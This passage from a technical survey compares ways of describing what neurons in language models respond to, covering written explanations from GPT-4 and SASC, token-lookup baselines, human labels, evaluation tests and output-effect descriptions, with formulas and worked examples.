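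An explanation can also score well despite being vague about context. EleutherAI notes that a simulator given a broad explanation could mark the token "stop" everywhere and still achieve a high correlation, even if the feature responds to it only in certain contexts. A word label would have the same weakness because it cannot specify context.

### The token-lookup baseline

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with a description that isn't a sentence. It is a table of the neuron's average activation on each token:

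$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,a_t \mid x_t = x\,]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $a_t$ is the neuron's activation there. To predict the activation on new text, a program looks up each token in the table and ignores the surrounding text. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a third method, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. Comparing this explanation with the full table shows how much is lost by summarising the table in a sentence.

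The table is the closest thing in the study to a concept label for the same neurons, though it is far more detailed than the labels of Na and colleagues. It also sets a limit on how well simpler labels can do. On the text used to build the table, the covariance between the activation and its prediction equals the variance of the prediction, so

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, m)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_m} = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_a}$$

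where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the activations and the predictions. No other rule that uses only the current token can reach a higher correlation on that text. A list of single words can therefore never beat the table there, and a written explanation can beat it only by using context.

An invented neuron responds to "like" in similes. A text of 40 tokens contains "like" four times, once in a simile, where the activation is 8, and the activation is 0 everywhere else. The table predicts the average of 2 for every "like", which gives a correlation of 0.48. The label "like" also scores 0.48, because correlation ignores scale. The explanation "the word *like* in similes" could score 1.00 if the simulator recognised the simile. In the real study, comparing explanations with token baselines helped the researchers find many neurons that did more than respond to particular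 tokens, including the simile neurons.

The table does better on a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens. It can store high values for both "law" and "cat", while a short explanation may mention only one. But a table with an entry for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens is too long for a person to read. Showing only the top few entries makes it readable, but also makes it an ordinary concept label with the same gaps as any other.

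### Summaries tested on synthetic text

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, combined the two approaches. Their method, SASC, starts from phrases that strongly activate a unit, as Kádár and colleagues did, but leaves the naming to a language model. It works on anything that turns a text into a single number, which includes a neuron averaged over a sentence:

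1. A program runs every three-word sequence from a corpus through the unit and keeps the 50 with the highest activations.
2. GPT-3 reads 30 of these, chosen at random, and writes five candidate explanations.
3. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes 20 sentences, half of which fit the explanation.
4. The program returns the candidate with the highest explanation score.

The score is the difference between the unit's average activation on the sentences that fit and on those that don't, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of its activations on the corpus:

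$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $f$ is the unit's activation, $\text{Text}^+$ is the set of sentences that fit, and $\text{Text}^-$ is the set of sentences that don't. This closely resembles the selectivity measure of Na and colleagues, but uses newly written sentences instead of repeated phrases.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 54 artificial units with known concepts. Each unit measures how close a text is in meaning to a phrase such as "related to math". The researchers then checked by hand whether SASC's explanation was essentially the same as the original phrase. They repeated the test with phrases from an unrelated dataset and with heavy noise added to the activations. The table gives the share of concepts recovered:

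| Method | Matching text | Unrelated text | Noisy activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASC | 88% | 67% | 68% |
| SASC without the synthetic sentences | 75% | 54% | 46% |

Testing the candidate explanations on new synthetic sentences helps in every setting, most of all when the activations are noisy. Noise pushes irrelevant phrases into the top 50, which can lead GPT-3 to write a wrong explanation. The test can then reveal the mistake, because the researchers added noise only in the summarising step.

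A word-based method did far worse. Singh and colleagues sorted the phrases in the corpus into 100 topics, found the five topics that best matched each unit's top phrases, and took the five leading words from each topic. This gave up to 25 words per unit, but at least one matched the correct concept for only 11% of units. A version of the method that Poerner and colleagues used to generate activating text recovered the correct concept for 9%.

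This gap makes word labels look worse than they are. The topics were the same for all units and often had little to do with a particular unit's concept. Na and colleagues take candidates from each unit's own top sentences, which should work much better. It would have been more informative to compare SASC with a list of the unit's top words and have a person check both.

The artificial units also suit written explanations unusually well because each responds to one concept that fits in a short phrase, unlike unit 001 or a unit that responds to both "law" and "cat". Atkinson and Feucht add that the phrases came from the same collection of datasets as the concepts, which could have inflated the results even in the test with unrelated text. One instructive error involved a unit that responds to ungrammatical text. SASC's explanation was just "language", perhaps because three words are rarely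 enough to show that a sentence is ungrammatical.

#### Four tests and three winners

The synthetic-text score falls very little when an explanation is too narrow. On the invented unit from the worked example, it reverses the order of the best two descriptions. The calculation treats each word as a text and uses "the" as the unrelated text. "Legal matters" covers "law", "legal" and "court", and "government" covers those three words and "tax". F1 counts any activation above zero as a response.

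| Description | Correlation | Synthetic-text score | Selectivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {law, legal} | 0.83 | **2.33** | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| "legal matters" | **0.99** | 2.10 | **0.80** | 0.86 |
| "government" | 0.34 | 1.64 | 0.67 | **1.00** |

The label has the best synthetic-text score because it covers only the two words with the highest activations. Also covering "court" lowers the average. The label's selectivity is lower because it leaves "court" in the comparison text, which raises that text's average.

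"Government" has a perfect F1 because it covers every word with an activation above zero, and the weak response to "tax" counts as much as the strong response to "law". With a threshold of 5, "legal matters" would have the perfect score instead.

With only five words, small choices have large effects, and a real evaluation would use much more text. The disagreement doesn't depend on the small sample, though, because each test measures something different. A claim that written explanations are better than labels, or the reverse, therefore means little without the test and the comparison text. A method that selects its descriptions by one score also has an advantage when researchers evaluate it with the same score.

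### Comparisons with labels written by people

This last problem affects the comparison that Singh and colleagues made on BERT. They didn't use BERT's neurons but its "transformer factors", which are directions that an earlier study had found with a forerunner of sparse autoencoders. People had already labelled some of these factors by hand, which gave the researchers 31 human descriptions to compare with SASC's:

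| SASC | Person |
|---|---|
| leaving or being left | the verb "left", in the sense of leaving or exiting |
| specific dates or months | consecutive years, used to name football seasons |
| publishing, media, or awards | an institution with its abbreviation |
| versions or translations | repetitive structure |

SASC's explanations had a higher synthetic-text score than the human descriptions in 61% of cases, and averaged 1.6 compared with 1.0. But SASC had used this score to choose the best of five candidates, while people wrote their descriptions without it. The sample is also small. If each description counts once, 61% is 19 wins out of 31, and a fair coin would give a result at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude only that their explanations can be similar in quality to the human ones.

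Several human descriptions concern the form of the text, such as an abbreviation after an institution's name. GPT-3 had to write sentences that fit these descriptions, and an average over a whole sentence may barely reflect one abbreviation. A correct human description could therefore get a low score. Testing both descriptions on real sentences, including some with institutions but no abbreviations and some with abbreviations but no institutions, could check this.

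Singh and colleagues also tested whether a factor's explanation helps to predict what the factor is useful for. They trained classifiers with an L1-style penalty that favoured using few factors, then read the explanations of the 25 factors with the largest weights. For news topics, 96% of these explanations were relevant to the task, compared with 44% for the sentiment of movie reviews and 35% for emotions in tweets. Relevance was easy to achieve for news, because the four topics include world news, sport and business, and an explanation as general as "geography" counted. The share of relevant explanations among randomly chosen factors would provide a baseline.

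Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, compared ChatGPT with human annotators more directly. They grouped words with similar representations inside a model such as BERT, then had ChatGPT name each group. ChatGPT's label was as good as or better than the human one in 75.5% of cases, and the human label was better in 21.6%.

These labels describe clusters of words, not single neurons, and a good cluster name doesn't have to predict activations. Still, naming a cluster is very close to one step of neuron labelling, turning a list like "what, who, where" into a name. The result suggests that a language model can usually do this step instead of a person.

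Unit 690 might be one of the exceptions. When the connection within a group was grammatical, ChatGPT often missed it and tended to give a shared meaning instead. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same concern about explainers in general, asking whether they are biased towards simple categories, such as city names, over relations such as subject-verb agreement. Probes with grammatical tags have the opposite bias, so an annotated label may still be the safer choice for properties such as tense or number.

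### Towards a common evaluation

Researchers who write explanations don't agree on a test either. Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests into five families:

- **Simulation** measures whether a language model can predict activations from the description.
- **Input-based tests** measure whether text that fits the description activates the unit, and whether other text doesn't.
- **Output-based tests** measure whether changing the unit affects the model's output as the description implies.
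- **Semantic similarity** compares the description with a known correct one.
- **Human evaluation** covers ratings of accuracy, clarity and usefulness.

Simulation is by far the most common way to evaluate descriptions. The survey lists eleven studies that use it in its original form and three that intervene on the unit and measure the output. One objection is that a high score may reflect the simulator's ability to recognise patterns rather than the quality of the description. This bias would be stronger for written explanations than for word lists, because the simulator has less to interpret in a list.

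Newer frameworks combine several of these tests. *FADE*, for example, measures both how a unit responds to text that fits its description and how amplifying the unit changes the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* comes closer to a comparison with concept labels, because it treats any description as a set of inputs where the concept is present. A word, a formula and a sentence can then all be scored the same way, although someone still has to decide which inputs fit a phrase such as "legal matters".

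Feldhus and Kopf call for a standard benchmark, with a set of units and agreed correct descriptions. It would make results from different studies comparable but would be hard to build, because nobody knows the correct description of most real neurons. Singh and colleagues solve this problem by using artificial units that are simpler than real ones. A benchmark could include more awkward artificial units, such as ones that respond to two unrelated concepts or to list structure, and accept descriptions in the form of word lists as well as sentences.

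A smaller study could compare the two kinds of description without knowing the correct answers. Researchers could label the same few hundred neurons with Na and colleagues' method, adapted to transformers, and with a current explainer. The same simulator would then use each description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, which should include near misses such as "tax" for the invented unit. Shuffled descriptions would provide a baseline. The study should also report the length of the descriptions, since a 30-word sentence has more chances to be right than a three-word label.

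### Describing what a unit does to the output

A unit can need one label for the text that activates it and another for its effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in a language model is active on "Supreme" and makes "Court" more likely as the next word. The right label is "Supreme" for its input and "Court" for its effect. A reader who saw only the top-activating text, without the words that follow, would probably label the neuron "Supreme".

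Researchers have two simple ways to describe the effect. One uses the neuron's output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, which determine what the neuron adds to the residual stream. If $u_x$ is the vector with which the model scores token $x$ as the next word, raising the activation by $\Delta a$ directly changes that score by

$$\Delta \ell_x \approx \Delta a \; (u_x \cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

The tokens with the largest values are the ones the neuron promotes. Finding them takes a single matrix multiplication and no text, but this ignores normalisation and everything later layers do with the neuron's output. The other method is to amplify the unit while the model processes real text and record which next tokens gain the most probability. This also captures indirect effects, but requires running the model again for each unit.

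Both methods produce a list of tokens, which is a concept label for the output. A language model can then turn the list into a sentence, as ChatGPT does when it names a cluster of words. In tests on neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in several models, explanations written from top-activating text were usually better than explanations written from these token lists at predicting which inputs activate a unit, but generally worse at predicting the unit's effect on the model's output text.

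Some concept labels were tested by their effect on a network's output long before written explanations existed. Bau and colleagues, for example, changed translations by overwriting a tense neuron. Their success can't be compared directly with the poor results of using GPT-4's explanations to choose which activations to swap, because the networks and tasks differ. Bau and colleagues also selected neurons that predicted the property they wanted to change, while GPT-4 explained every neuron from the text that activated it. OpenAI nevertheless hopes to extend its method to whole circuits of neurons and attention heads, which would require describing what each part passes on.
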